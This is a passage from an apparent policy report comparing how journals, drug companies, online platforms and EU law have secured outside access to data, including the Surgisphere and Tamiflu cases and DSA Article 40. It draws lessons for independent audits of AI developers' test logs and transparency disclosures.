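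Here "time" counts 50-day periods from the start of the rule, and "post" is 0 for articles submitted before the rule and 1 for those submitted after. β₁ is the trend before the rule, β₂ is the jump when the rule began, and β₃ is any change in the trend afterward. If the rule had made no difference, β₂ and β₃ would both be near zero. An article submitted just after the rule began was about 1.5 times as likely to have a statement as one submitted just before, and the upward trend then became steeper.

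A data statement does not guarantee usable data, so the team checked the files. They counted data as reusable if the files opened, contained every measured variable for each participant, and had understandable labels. By that standard, 23 of the 417 earlier articles had reusable data (6%), compared with 85 of the 174 later ones (49%). Many files labelled as supplementary data held research materials instead. More than a fifth of the later articles had no data statement, although the editors knew of no author who had requested an exemption, so the journal was evidently publishing papers that broke the rule. Compliance improved with time, and towards the end of the study nearly all articles had a statement and about 75% had reusable data.

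A much wider comparison also found that data were available more often when journals required them. For *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) looked for the data behind 600 papers published from 2009 to 2018 in 62 journals, and emailed the authors when they found nothing online. They obtained data for 146 papers (24%). The figure was 16% in journals with no requirement, 87.5% in those that required data, 66% in those that required data and code, and 100% in those that also checked whether the results could be reproduced.

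These gaps are too large to dismiss, but they probably overstate the rules' effect. Journals chose their own rules, and journals in economics and political science, where sharing was already more common, were far more likely to have a rule. The lower figure for the apparently stricter rule on data and code also suggests that the journals differed in other ways. Only two of the 62 journals ran reproducibility checks even in 2018, so the 100% figure is based on very little data.

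Journals that appointed a data editor provide better evidence that checking helps. A data editor enforces the sharing rule and usually reruns a paper's calculations before publication. Brodeur et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, tracked 12 leading journals in those two fields. In 2014, 59% of the journals' papers came with replication files, the data and code needed to repeat the analysis. By 2021 to 2023 the share had settled near 90%. Where a journal appointed a data editor during the period, much of the improvement came within a year of the appointment, which is hard to explain by a slow change in attitudes.

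The same change came more slowly to journals in ecology and evolution. *From policy to practice* used records of initial submissions from two editorial offices and found higher rates of data sharing after a mandate, although many authors did not comply at first. It attributes the low compliance partly to journals not enforcing their rules and partly to unclear or inconsistent wording.

Rewards can also increase reported data sharing. Hardwicke and colleagues describe an earlier study of *Psychological Science*, which began to print a badge on papers with open data. The share of articles reporting available data rose from about 2.5% to 39.5%, but 50 of the 111 datasets reported as available were missing, incomplete, incorrect or poorly documented. According to *Assessing computational reproducibility in Behavior Research Methods*, *Psychological Science* has since dropped the badges. It now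 requires authors to post materials and analysis scripts or justify their absence, and has appointed editors who can test whether the reported results are reproducible.

### Rules that accepted a promise

Other journals required authors to share data, but only after publication. Since 2011, *Science* has required authors to supply data and code to readers who ask. *An empirical analysis of journal policy effectiveness for computational reproducibility* (2018) tested this policy on a random sample of 204 papers. The team obtained materials for 44% of the papers and estimated that 26% had reproducible findings. Tedersoo's requests to authors in *Nature* and *Science* succeeded 39% of the time, so the written requirement may have made little difference, although the two samples are not closely comparable.

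For clinical trials, the *BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine* went further and made data sharing an explicit condition of publication. For *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals* (2018), Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues sought the data for all 37 eligible trials submitted after the rules took effect. Under the data statements for 23 of these trials, readers had to email the trial's authors. The team sent a first email and up to three reminders.

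Naudet and colleagues received data for 19 of the 37 trials, and the data were usable for 17 (46%). They had decided beforehand that an effective rule should produce data for more than 80%. Of the other 18 trials, nine yielded no data because the researchers never replied or stopped replying after agreeing to share, and six yielded none because the researchers refused. One team wanted £607 to prepare the data from its two trials, which Naudet and colleagues declined to pay because others had shared for free. Negotiations over the last trial were still under way when the study closed after seven months. Nobody cited patient privacy, which is surprising for medical records and a reason for caution when other data holders cite it. Researchers who sent data took a median of four days.

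This was better than the seven datasets that Rowhani-Farid and Barnett had obtained from 50 *BMJ* papers. But their sample included many kinds of research and went back to 2009, so the condition of publication may explain only part of the difference.

Most medical journals ask for less. In 2016 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include the leading general journals, proposed that authors release each participant's data within six months of publishing a trial. After objections, the committee decided in 2017 to require only a data sharing statement, in which authors may say they will not share their data.

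Danchev, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Data Sharing After Implementation of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors ...*, examined 487 trial reports in *JAMA*, the *Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In 334 of them (69%), the authors declared that they would share data. Anyone could download the participants' records for two of those 334, both about the same trial. For the rest, readers were told to apply to the authors, a company, a committee or a repository.

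Danchev and colleagues could check the 89 articles that named a repository. They found the data listed there, available on application, for 17 (19%). For 37 of the other 72, the authors had made access conditional on the end of an embargo or the approval of a product, so the data may have become available later. The remaining 35 (39% of the 89) had no such explanation. Another 143 articles told readers to ask the authors for data, but the team did not send requests, so nobody knows how many would have led to access.

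Authors promised data least often when a company funded the trial. They declared sharing for 61% of industry-funded trials and 89% of those funded by the US National Institutes of Health. For the industry-funded trials with promised data, 63% of the declarations directed readers to the company and 32% delayed access until a product was approved. Membership in a shared industry repository made no visible difference to how often companies promised data.

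Requiring a data-sharing statement does not seem to change what authors do. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* (Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues, 2022) compared 65 trials published before the editors' rule with 65 published after it, and found no association between the rule and data sharing. Times Higher Education's *Tackle 'weak' enforcement of data sharing rules, journals told* cites an analysis of 7,750 biomedical papers from 2015 to 2020. In 9% of the papers, authors pledged to make all their data public, but they did so in only 3% of the papers.

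Journals can still act when authors promise to share data and then don't. Nuijten, whose group failed to get the *JAMA Psychiatry* data, suggests that a journal could retract the paper until the data appear, publish a statement of concern, or correct the data statement to show that the data are not available. Any of these would give authors a reason to keep their promise after publication, when the journal can no longer refuse to publish the paper.

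The table compares these results, but its last column mixes different standards. The *Cognition* team checked whether the files were complete, while the figure for economics and political science counts papers with replication files attached.

| Journals | What the journal required | Papers | Data obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Molecular Brain*, suspicious results only | Raw data before review, checked by the editor | 41 | 1 (2%) |
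| *Cognition*, before its rule | Nothing | 417 | 23 (6%) |
| *Cognition*, after its rule | Public data before publication, unevenly enforced | 174 | 85 (49%) |
| 12 economics and political science journals, 2021–2023 | Public data and code, usually checked by a data editor | – | About 90% |
| *Science*, after its 2011 rule | Data and code on request after publication | 204 | 44% |
| *BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*, trials | Sharing as a condition of publication, mostly on request | 37 | 17 (46%) |
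| *JAMA*, *Lancet* and *New England Journal of Medicine*, trials naming a repository | A statement only | 89 | 17 (19%) |

Apart from *Molecular Brain*, the highest rate comes from journals where somebody usually looked at the files before publication. Differences between fields explain some of this, since economists often analyse public statistics, which are easier to release than patients' records. But the same journals improved quickly after they appointed data editors, which suggests that inspection itself matters. A safety framework in which an AI developer only promises to share logs with auditors looks more like the medical editors' rule, unless somebody checks the logs before the model is released.

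### Papers that went elsewhere

*Molecular Brain* is also at the bottom of the table because its authors could publish elsewhere. Of the 40 manuscripts that they withdrew or Miyakawa rejected, 14 later appeared in other journals. Twelve of those were in journals that required or recommended sharing data on request, so Miyakawa wrote to their authors again, by email and post, to ask for the data behind one figure. Ten did not answer, one refused, and one sent data for a single sample per condition instead of six.

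Studies of published papers miss the manuscripts that never reached print after a data request. At *Molecular Brain*, every manuscript published after such a request had adequate data, but only 2% of the authors who received a request got that far. The figures for *Cognition* and for the economics and political science journals count only published papers, so they may overstate how many authors complied with the rule.

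Hardwicke and colleagues looked for signs that authors had abandoned *Cognition*. The share of each year's authors who had also published there in the previous three years held steady after the rule, and the number of articles per year went up. This makes a mass departure unlikely, but regular authors are the least likely to leave, and newcomers who favoured open data could have replaced others who did not. The journal had also announced the rule online more than three months ahead, which gave reluctant authors time to submit early.

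Authors can avoid a rule more easily when fewer rival journals have one. In 2024, according to *From policy to practice*, 38% of 275 journals that publish ecology and evolution research mandated data sharing, and 59% of those, or about 23% of all the journals, wanted the data for peer review. *Journal Research Data Policies in Materials Science* (2026) found that only 7% of journals in that field required public sharing of all data in every case, and another 1.8% required all data during peer review. Materials scientists who dislike such rules can therefore submit to many other journals.

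By mid-2025, 94% of the economics and political science journals that Miske and colleagues followed required data, code or reproducibility checks, compared with 43% of the journals in other fields. Across all 62 journals, the share requiring data rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% in mid-2025, and the share running reproducibility checks rose from 3% to 19%. Economists could hardly avoid these rules without giving up the leading journals, which probably helps to explain why so many comply.

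AI developers can release a model without an external audit, so any count of how often auditors received logs should include the developers who declined the audit after hearing the terms. Counting only those who agreed would be the same mistake as judging *Molecular Brain* only by the papers it published.

### What people could do with the data

When authors supplied data, other researchers could usually get close to the published numbers, though often only with help. Hardwicke and colleagues took 35 *Cognition* articles with reusable data and tried to recalculate 1,324 values behind a main finding in each, choosing analyses that a competent graduate student could perform. They had problems with 24 articles and asked the authors for help, which all of them gave. The team reproduced every value to within 10% for 22 articles, half of them only with the authors' help. The other 13 had at least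 one value that the team could not reproduce, but no result changed from significant to nonsignificant or the reverse. The original conclusions seemed safe in ten of the 13, and the team could not judge the other three. The most common cause of problems was an incomplete or ambiguous description of the analysis, which could make it impossible to identify excluded participants in the file.

The clinical trials did somewhat better. Naudet and colleagues fully reproduced the main results of 14 of the 17 trials they examined. They found errors in two others, but these did not change the conclusions. The paper on the remaining trial did not describe its methods well enough for them to repeat the analysis.

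*The reproducibility of statistical results in psychological research* reports an attempt to recalculate 232 key statistical claims in 46 articles, published in three APA journals in 2012, from unpublished raw data that the researchers had supplied. The team reproduced 163 claims (70%), but for 18 of these it had to depart from the published description of the analysis. Of the 185 claims presented as significant, 13 (7%) were no longer significant when recalculated. The journals had not required researchers to prepare these files for outsiders as a condition of publication, but all the files came from researchers willing to share them.

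Miske and colleagues exactly reproduced 75% of the papers for which they had data and code, but only 43% of those for which they had data alone and had to write the analysis themselves. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a review of open-science research, reports a similar finding by Laurinavichyute and colleagues, who saw limited gains from data-sharing policies and much larger ones when authors also shared code. For an auditor of an AI system, the equivalent of the code is the program that ran and graded the test. Without it, the auditor might be unable to recompute the score, even with every transcript.

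Access to code also lets researchers find mistakes that an exact recalculation would repeat. Brodeur and colleagues had teams of researchers examine 110 papers from the journals that enforced their rules. The teams reproduced about 85% of the published results but found coding errors in about a quarter of the papers. Some were serious, such as large numbers of duplicated observations or a mislabeled treatment variable. Most of the journals had already appointed data editors to rerun the calculations, which suggests that those checks tested whether the code produced the published numbers more than whether the code was right.

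Even in these journals, only about 30% of the papers came with the raw data and the code used to clean it, though nearly all included a cleaned dataset. For the rest, a reader could repeat the final calculation but couldn't see what the authors had dropped or recoded beforehand. An AI developer could similarly meet a loosely worded rule by providing a spreadsheet of scores for each test item instead of the full logs.

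## When a company holds the data: the Surgisphere retractions, drug trials and online platforms

Most authors who received the requests described so far worked at universities, and sharing their data would have taken some time and perhaps hurt their pride. A company may sell its records, or a product whose reputation depends on them. AI developers are in a similar position, so companies in medicine and social media are a closer precedent for them than psychologists who received requests by letter.

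### A database that no outsider saw

In spring 2020 Surgisphere, a small company near Chicago, said it held the electronic records of Covid-19 patients from hospitals around the world. Its founder and chief executive, Sapan Desai, wrote two papers based on these records with academic doctors. The first, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 1 May, covered 8,910 patients in 169 hospitals and reported that ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood pressure drug, did not raise the risk of death. The second, published in the *Lancet* on 22 May, covered 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals and examined hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that many people were promoting as a Covid-19 treatment. It reported that 18% of patients who took the drug had died, compared with 9% of untreated patients. The World Health Organization paused its trial of the drug, and, as *COVID-19 therapeutics* recounts,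 France's drug regulator stopped trials there from enrolling new patients.

Readers soon found reasons to doubt the *Lancet* paper without seeing any of its records. The most obvious, described in Bloomberg Law's *The Tiny Data Firm at the Center of the Hydroxychloroquine Storm*, was Surgisphere's size. The company claimed to have 11 employees, yet it had supposedly reached agreements with some 1,200 hospitals to share sensitive records and had processed the data within weeks. The paper also counted 73 deaths in Australia by 21 April, when the official total was 67. Surgisphere blamed this on an Asian hospital that it had filed under Australia. More than 200 scientists signed a letter to the *Lancet* that listed such anomalies and asked which hospitals had supplied the records. *Guardian* journalists contacted seven Australian hospitals, and none had heard of the company.

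An earlier warning came from an April 2020 preprint, a paper posted without peer review, that used the same database. *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* describes this preprint, which gave a death rate of 0.7% for patients who took ivermectin, a drug for parasites, and 18.6% for those who did not. That is a 96% reduction in deaths, which few drugs for any disease achieve.

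On 2 June the *Lancet* published an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about a paper while questions remain open. By then, Desai's three co-authors on that paper had arranged an independent audit with his consent. According to their statement, reprinted in the blog post *Thank you, James Watson. Thank you, Peter Ellis* (2020), the auditors were to establish where the records came from, confirm that the database was complete and repeat the published analyses. Surgisphere then refused to transfer the full dataset, its contracts with clients, or the full report of an earlier audit against an international (ISO) standard, saying that this would break client agreements and confidentiality requirements.

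After the auditors withdrew, the three co-authors retracted the *Lancet* paper on 4 June, 13 days after publication, because they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources" (retraction notice, quoted in The Scientist, *Lancet Retracts Surgisphere’s Study on Hydroxychloroquine*). The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the other paper the same day, and that paper's authors admitted that not all of them had had access to the raw data.

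Masquelet (2025), in *Misconduct in science and medicine*, treats the affair as fraud, and no outsider has confirmed that the database existed. The refusal alone would not prove fraud, because a company with genuine hospital contracts might have given the same reason. The impossible death count and the hospitals' denials are much stronger evidence. But a genuine company could have offered some other check, such as letting the auditors read the contracts in its offices or telephone a few of the hospitals.

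Hydroxychloroquine did turn out to be ineffective against Covid-19. On 5 June the organisers of RECOVERY, a large British trial that assigned treatments at random, announced that the drug had not reduced deaths among hospital patients. But that result came from the trial's own patients and doesn't make Surgisphere's database any more credible.

### What the *Lancet* changed

The *Lancet* group changed its rules in September 2020. More than one author must now declare that they have directly accessed and verified the data, and if a company is involved, one of those authors must be from the academic team. According to MDedge's *Could the Surgisphere Lancet and NEJM retractions debacle happen again?*, when a paper uses a large real-world dataset, editors must also find at least one reviewer who knows that dataset in detail. If the dataset is very large, they must add an expert in data science.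 The journals now also ask reviewers whether they have concerns about research integrity.

The rule about authors would have stopped the Surgisphere papers if the academics had answered truthfully. But none of the changes gives the data to the journal itself. Harlan Krumholz, a Yale cardiologist, told The Hospitalist that no journal can audit a private database like this, "so ultimately, it boils down to trust." The US Food and Drug Administration does not oversee such databases either.

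Surgisphere shows that an uninspected dataset can get through peer review at two leading journals and affect patients' treatment within days. It doesn't show how often this happens. Suppose that N papers rest on data held by companies, that a share f of them would fail an inspection, and that the chance of anyone exposing such a failure is d. Then

expected number of exposed papers = N × f × d

If one paper in 1,000 is exposed as bad, the actual share of bad papers is about 0.1% when every bad paper is exposed, but 2% when only one in 20 is. Nobody knows the total number of papers or the chance that a bad one is exposed. That chance was probably unusually high in Surgisphere's case, because the *Lancet* paper interrupted drug trials during a pandemic and hundreds of scientists read it closely. *Open science saves lives* counted four peer-reviewed Covid-19 papers retracted soon after publication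 over possible fabrication or falsification. Two of them relied on Surgisphere, so the four papers have at most three independent sources.

The case is just as weak as evidence of how often companies refuse audits. Even if they granted 95% of audit requests, a refusal like this one would still occur once in every 20.

### Forty months for the Tamiflu reports

Roche, a Swiss drug company, certainly had the data that researchers wanted. Governments had spent billions of dollars stockpiling its influenza drug Tamiflu (oseltamivir), partly because Roche said the drug prevented complications and kept people out of hospital. The Cochrane Collaboration, an international network that reviews medical evidence, set out to check this claim for the British government. It rested on ten trials, eight of which had never been published in full, and Cochrane concluded in 2009 that it could not rely on them.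 The *BMJ*'s editor, Godlee (2012), reminded a member of Roche's board of this in *Open letter to Roche about oseltamivir trial data*.

Cochrane asked for the clinical study reports, which companies write for drug regulators. Each report can run to thousands of pages and includes the trial's plan, its methods of analysis and detailed tables, sometimes with entries for individual patients. These reports give more detail than a published paper but less than the individual patient records, though Godlee called them raw data. The closest equivalent in AI would be a developer's full internal report on a safety test.

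In December 2009 Roche promised in the *BMJ* to give researchers the full reports. It then supplied 3,200 pages. A full report usually has four or five parts. When the *BMJ* asked why Cochrane had not received all of them, Roche answered that the 3,200 pages were detailed enough to address the researchers' questions, so the company was deciding how much evidence its critics needed. In January 2012 Peter Doshi, a member of the Cochrane team, said that Roche had still not provided one complete report, according to Medical Xpress' *Effects of Tamiflu still uncertain, warn experts* (2012). The team did get some reports from the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, and Pharmafile noted that the team found inconsistencies.

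Godlee opened a public campaign in October 2012 and published the correspondence. In March 2013 Roche pledged to release the reports, apparently with conditions, according to Medical Xpress' *Cochrane group skeptical about latest Roche pledges* (2013). On 2 April, nearly 40 months after the first promise, Roche agreed to hand over reports of all 74 trials it had sponsored. Applied Clinical Trials' *Roche Agree to Release All Trial Data on Tamiflu Drug* (2013) adds that Roche would first edit them to protect patients' confidentiality and "legitimate commercial interests".

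The reports changed the conclusion. Cochrane's 2014 review found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. It found that the drug did not reduce hospital admissions and that it increased nausea and vomiting. According to Testing Treatments' *Tamiflu*, the reviewers found that the published papers covered only a highly selective part of the evidence.

Hardwicke's and Naudet's teams had mostly confirmed the original conclusions, but they were checking the calculations in published papers. Cochrane's main problem was trials that nobody outside Roche could read, and the *BMJ* asked whether anyone else knew how many trials there had been. An auditor who receives the logs of every published AI test may similarly need a list of the developer's unpublished tests.

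### What moved Roche

Roche gave way within six months of the *BMJ*'s public campaign, after three years of private letters had achieved little. The campaign may not have been the only cause, because other pressures arrived at about the same time. Infection Control Today's *BMJ Editor Urges Roche to Release Tamiflu Trial Data* reports that the European Medicines Agency had begun infringement proceedings over Roche's safety reporting, including its handling of around 80,000 reports. The proceedings did not concern Cochrane's request, but they gave Roche a reason to avoid looking secretive. The agency was also releasing study reports itself, so Roche could no longer be sure of keeping its own reports private.

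GSK, which sold a rival influenza drug, had meanwhile offered to share trial data with researchers who had a reasonable scientific question and a research plan and promised to publish their findings, according to CIDRAP's *BMJ renews pressure on Roche to release all Tamiflu trial data*. Refusing probably became a greater risk to Roche's reputation once another company had shown that sharing was practical.

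The *BMJ* had no direct leverage over Roche, because regulators had approved Tamiflu years earlier and Roche didn't need another paper in the journal to sell it. Godlee used publicity to put pressure on the company instead. In the Surgisphere case, the journals could retract the papers, but retracting them did not produce any data.

### Repositories with a panel in the middle

GSK's offer grew into ClinicalStudyDataRequest (CSDR), a website where researchers can apply to several companies for individual participants' trial records. By the time *Opening clinical trial data* appeared, the site listed over 2,100 trials from 12 companies. Applicants submit a plan for analysing the data and publishing the results, and an independent panel decides whether to approve it. The companies sign an agreement, remove identifying details and load the data onto a secure system. Applicants never receive a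 copy of the data and can run only the analyses the system allows. Researchers who had submitted four proposals called the process "time consuming and demotivating".

The YODA Project at Yale University, which Krumholz helped found, works in a similar way. It began in 2011 with the medical device maker Medtronic, after critics said that papers Medtronic had funded understated the harms of a bone-growth product. Johnson & Johnson joined in 2014. A third repository, Vivli, opened in July 2018 as a neutral broker and became the largest, according to *Health Data Sharing Platforms*. It lets researchers download some datasets and restricts others to a secure system.

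A repository's approval rate can look generous because it leaves out trials that nobody may request. *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* reports that by August 2018 researchers had sent 161 inquiries about more than 200 Johnson & Johnson trials that the project's site did not already list. The company could make 124 of those trials available, or at most 62%. The others were usually early safety trials in healthy volunteers, trials that were unfinished or had ended less than 18 months before, or trials of products that regulators had not yet approved. Researchers could argue for an exception for an early safety trial, but only one had tried.

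A random sample of trials gives a better estimate of how often an outsider can get the data. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* randomly sampled 62 of the main studies behind medicines approved in the EU between 2017 and 2019, and sought the participants' records for all of them. The researchers received data for ten (16%), after a median wait of 253 days, and reproduced the main conclusions of all ten.

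Several of the delays did not involve an outright refusal. Three trials were not yet on YODA when the team first asked for them in May 2020. YODA reported in March 2021 that they had become available, and the data arrived that October, 17 months after the first request. Some of the time was spent waiting for the team's own lawyers to approve the agreements.

In another case, Pfizer had bought a trial's data, but the repository Vivli told the team that Pfizer did not have them and referred the team to the original investigator, who no longer had any rights over them. After Vivli cleared this up, Pfizer refused access on the grounds that the team's proposal, to check whether the trial's published result was correct, lacked scientific merit.

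Vivli's *Reasons for Denial of Data Requests* lists a similar case. Biogen, a US drug company, denied data to a project on whether trial results could be reproduced, saying the project needed data the trial had not collected. That is an odd objection to a project meant to repeat published analyses, although there may have been a technical reason that the list does not give. If a company can judge the merit of a request, it can refuse an audit without saying that it objects to audits.

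Researchers who persisted sometimes got the data. *Obtaining and managing data sets for individual participant data meta-analysis* describes two trials that were missing from CSDR. One company had not prepared its data, and the other was still joining the site. The researchers emailed CSDR and arranged a call about the first trial, and they eventually received both datasets. The application took them no more than an hour to fill in.

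### Facebook's incomplete dataset

Researchers want social media companies' records for a different purpose, usually to study a platform's effects on its users. The most ambitious voluntary arrangement was Social Science One, which the political scientists Gary King and Nathaniel Persily set up with Facebook in 2018. A commission of academics would choose the projects, Facebook would supply the data, and researchers could publish without Facebook's approval, a term that would also benefit external auditors of AI developers.

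Delivery took far longer than planned. In February 2020 Facebook released the main dataset, which described how people had viewed and shared about 38 million web addresses. Facebook had added statistical noise to protect users' privacy. In September 2021 it told the researchers that the data left out roughly half of its US users, those whose political leanings it had not estimated. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, had noticed that the numbers did not match a public Facebook report.

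Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error, and nothing suggests that it meant to mislead anyone. But researchers had been using the data for a year and a half, and they might not have found the gap without a second source for comparison. An AI auditor who receives logs from a developer also needs an independent way to check that none are missing.

Companies can also end access they grant voluntarily. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, recalls that in 2023 Twitter, now X, withdrew free research access to its API, a channel through which other programs can request its data. Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed its widely used monitoring tool CrowdTangle the following year.

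### A legal right to platform data

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data even when a company is unwilling to share it. The right covers only platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, and only research on "systemic risks", such as illegal content or threats to elections. Klinger, Ohme and Seiling argue in *Open Sesame?* (2026) that no major industry has previously had a comparable duty to independent researchers.

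Article 40 of the Digital Services Act has two routes. For public data, such as politicians' posts, a researcher applies to the platform, which decides whether the applicant qualifies. For non-public data, such as what teenagers saw in their feeds, the researcher applies to a national regulator. The regulator in the country where the company is based, usually Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, makes the decision. If it approves, it sends the company a formal demand called a reasoned request. The company cannot simply refuse, but it can ask for amendments and must then suggest an alternative. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide by the law firm Matheson, adds that the two sides may go to mediation and that a company can challenge the demand under Irish law.

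### Public data, with the platform as judge

Platforms' own disclosures show that acceptance rates have risen. Klinger and colleagues report that TikTok accepted 34% of applications in the second half of 2024 and 76% in the first half of 2025, while YouTube's rate rose from 33% to 61%.

Researchers' experiences differ sharply by company. *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*, a July 2026 WIRED story copied by Too Long Didn't Read, gives figures from the DSA40 Collaboratory, a German project that collects researchers' reports of their applications. Of 46 applications, platforms had approved 20 and rejected 14. TikTok had approved 11 of 13, and X had rejected 11 of 23. Four months earlier, the project's staff had said that X rejected about three-quarters of applications, according to *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (Bruns, 2026).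 Both figures for X could be correct if many of the 23 applications were still undecided.

Reporting is voluntary, and the project's coordinator thinks the true rejection rate is higher. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), which combined a survey with 19 interviews, also found that most applicants had received a rejection or no reply. TikTok gives a more favourable account, reporting that it approved 130 applications in the EU in the second half of 2025.

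X took an average of 69 days to decide on an application, TikTok 32 and YouTube 13, although YouTube's figure comes from only three applications. Tech Policy Press' *In Critical Condition* mentions waits of more than 200 days. Bruns notes that researchers repeatedly found the data that platforms provided to be incomplete when they compared it with material they had collected themselves. TikTok also limits how many records a researcher can retrieve each day.

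Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin non-profit, applied to X in April 2024 for data on political debate before Germany's next federal election. X refused in November, and the group sued in February 2025, the month of the election. The court ruled that X should have granted access. X then refused the group's request for data to study Hungary's election. When the group sued again, a Berlin court ruled that it should have done so in Ireland, but an appeal court reversed that decision. The group now wonders whether suing over every application is worth the time.

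### Enforcement up to late 2026

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the Commission found that X had used restrictive eligibility rules, delayed its reviews, set tight quotas and blocked researchers from collecting public data themselves. X appealed in February 2026.

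X also had to propose remedies, and the European Commission announced on 16 July that it had approved them (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X promised free access, faster decisions and a fairer screening process, and has six months to make these changes. An outside auditor will check its progress. Tech Policy Press' *What X’s Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* notes that the board of national regulators had called the plan "overall inadequate to address the infringement".

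The Commission also preliminarily found in October 2025 that Meta and TikTok had not given researchers adequate access to public data, DW reported. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, published on 30 November 2026, made some of Meta's promises legally binding. These cover users' reports of illegal content and complaints about moderation, but not researchers' access.

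TikTok's acceptance rate rose before those preliminary findings, so they can't have caused the rise. The investigation that led to them might have, because the Commission opened it in February 2024 and named researchers' access as one of its subjects.

### Non-public data, with a regulator as judge

The right to non-public data took effect only after the Commission set detailed rules, according to its *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025). The application website opened on 28 October 2025, and a Dutch team applied for TikTok data that day. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) reports that the Irish regulator replied on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, that the application had failed five of seven criteria. The regulator said, among other things, that the team had not proved its independence from commercial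 interests or shown that it could keep the data secure. The regulator turned the team down, although WIRED's story attributes the decision to TikTok.

Researchers had filed 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The next day, Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reported a Commission official's statement that nobody had yet obtained any data. Regulators had still not approved any applications by 16 September, according to a conference talk that Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS gave that day, which Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) summarises.

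According to the same talk, the EU now counts ChatGPT as a very large search engine, so Article 40 applies to at least one leading AI product. Under it, researchers can ask for data that help them judge whether a service's safeguards work. It is unknown whether this includes evaluation logs, because no researcher has yet tested the limits of the right against any company.

### Voluntary, brokered and compelled access compared

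The table sets the cases side by side. A broker here is a repository that stands between the company and the researcher.

| Case | Kind of access | Requested | Result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgisphere audit, 2020 | Voluntary | 1 database | Refused | – |
| Tamiflu reports | Voluntary, under public pressure | 74 trials | All promised, after editing by Roche | Nearly 40 months |
| Johnson & Johnson trials not yet listed on YODA | Brokered | More than 200 trials | 124 opened to requests (at most 62%) | – |
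| Main trials behind new EU medicines | Mostly voluntary or brokered | 62 trials | 10 datasets received (16%) | Median 253 days |
| Public platform data, applications tracked in the EU | Legal duty, platform decides | 46 applications | 20 approved (43%) | Average of 13 to 69 days, by platform |
| Non-public platform data in the EU | Legal duty, regulator decides | 49 applications by May 2026 | None approved by September 2026 | More than 10 months |

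The strongest legal right had the lowest success rate so far, but no company had yet received a demand that it could resist, so the rate is not evidence that compulsion fails against companies. Regulators were still reviewing the applications, using new criteria that researchers had no experience of meeting. A law giving auditors access to AI developers' logs might well have a similarly slow first year.

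TikTok and X behaved very differently under the same legal duty when each decided on requests for its own data. An average across companies would therefore have predicted neither company's behaviour well, and the same may be true of AI developers. X promised to change its procedures only after it was fined, and an AI developer that faces no penalty has less reason to change its own.

Repositories made requests more orderly, but companies still decided whether to share their data, as Pfizer's refusal shows. Naudet and colleagues' 46% success rate suggests that making data sharing a condition of publication works better than using a broker, but the evidence is weak because the two samples differed in who had paid for the trials.

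Only the 16% for EU medicines is close to a rate of data release, because the higher percentages count permissions. Some of the 20 applicants approved for platform data will have received incomplete records, and a researcher who asked YODA about one of the 124 trials still had to apply for its data.

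## What AI developers disclose publicly and what law and courts compel

AI developers publish test scores, safety reports and descriptions of how they built their models, and they can write them without showing anyone the underlying records. Two projects regularly count what companies make public. Their figures leave out most of what an auditor may see in confidence, so a low disclosure score doesn't prove that a company refuses auditors.

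### Twenty-three requests for a transparency report

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose about their main foundation model, a large general-purpose model such as those behind chatbots. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked each of 23 companies for a report addressing 100 questions, or indicators. Seven companies (30%) sent one, compared with 14 of 19 (74%) for the previous edition.

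The second list was longer and included Chinese developers for the first time, which may explain part of the drop. But only half of the 14 companies that had sent a report in 2024 sent another. Wan and colleagues name seven companies that declined, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, and two that never replied. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy, a reason many academics also gave Tedersoo's team.

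The index covers 13 companies. Six of them, including Anthropic and xAI, had not sent reports, so the researchers compiled reports for them. They searched public documents by hand and had an AI agent search the same material separately. For each company, the agent found information the researchers had missed on an average of 13 of the 100 indicators, and missed information they had found on eight. Some companies may therefore have received zeros in indexes like this one only because nobody found the right page.

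Two researchers scored every answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. Each company could then dispute its scores, and these exchanges raised the average by almost ten points. This procedure tests whether a statement meets the wording of an indicator, but not whether the statement is true. A company can also earn some points by explaining that it lacks the information or that a contract forbids sharing it.

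The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. The fall is an imperfect measure of declining openness because the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged. They adapted 36 others, wrote 55 new ones and made several deliberately stricter. Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power and energy it had used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Fewer companies were willing to send a report, which is probably better evidence of a change in attitude than the lower average score.

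### Training data

Companies disclosed least about their training data. Five indicators cover the data's size, languages and subject matter, whether any outsider has direct access, and whether the company's description would let someone else reassemble the data. Companies met 15% of these indicators on average, and eight of the 13, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, met none.

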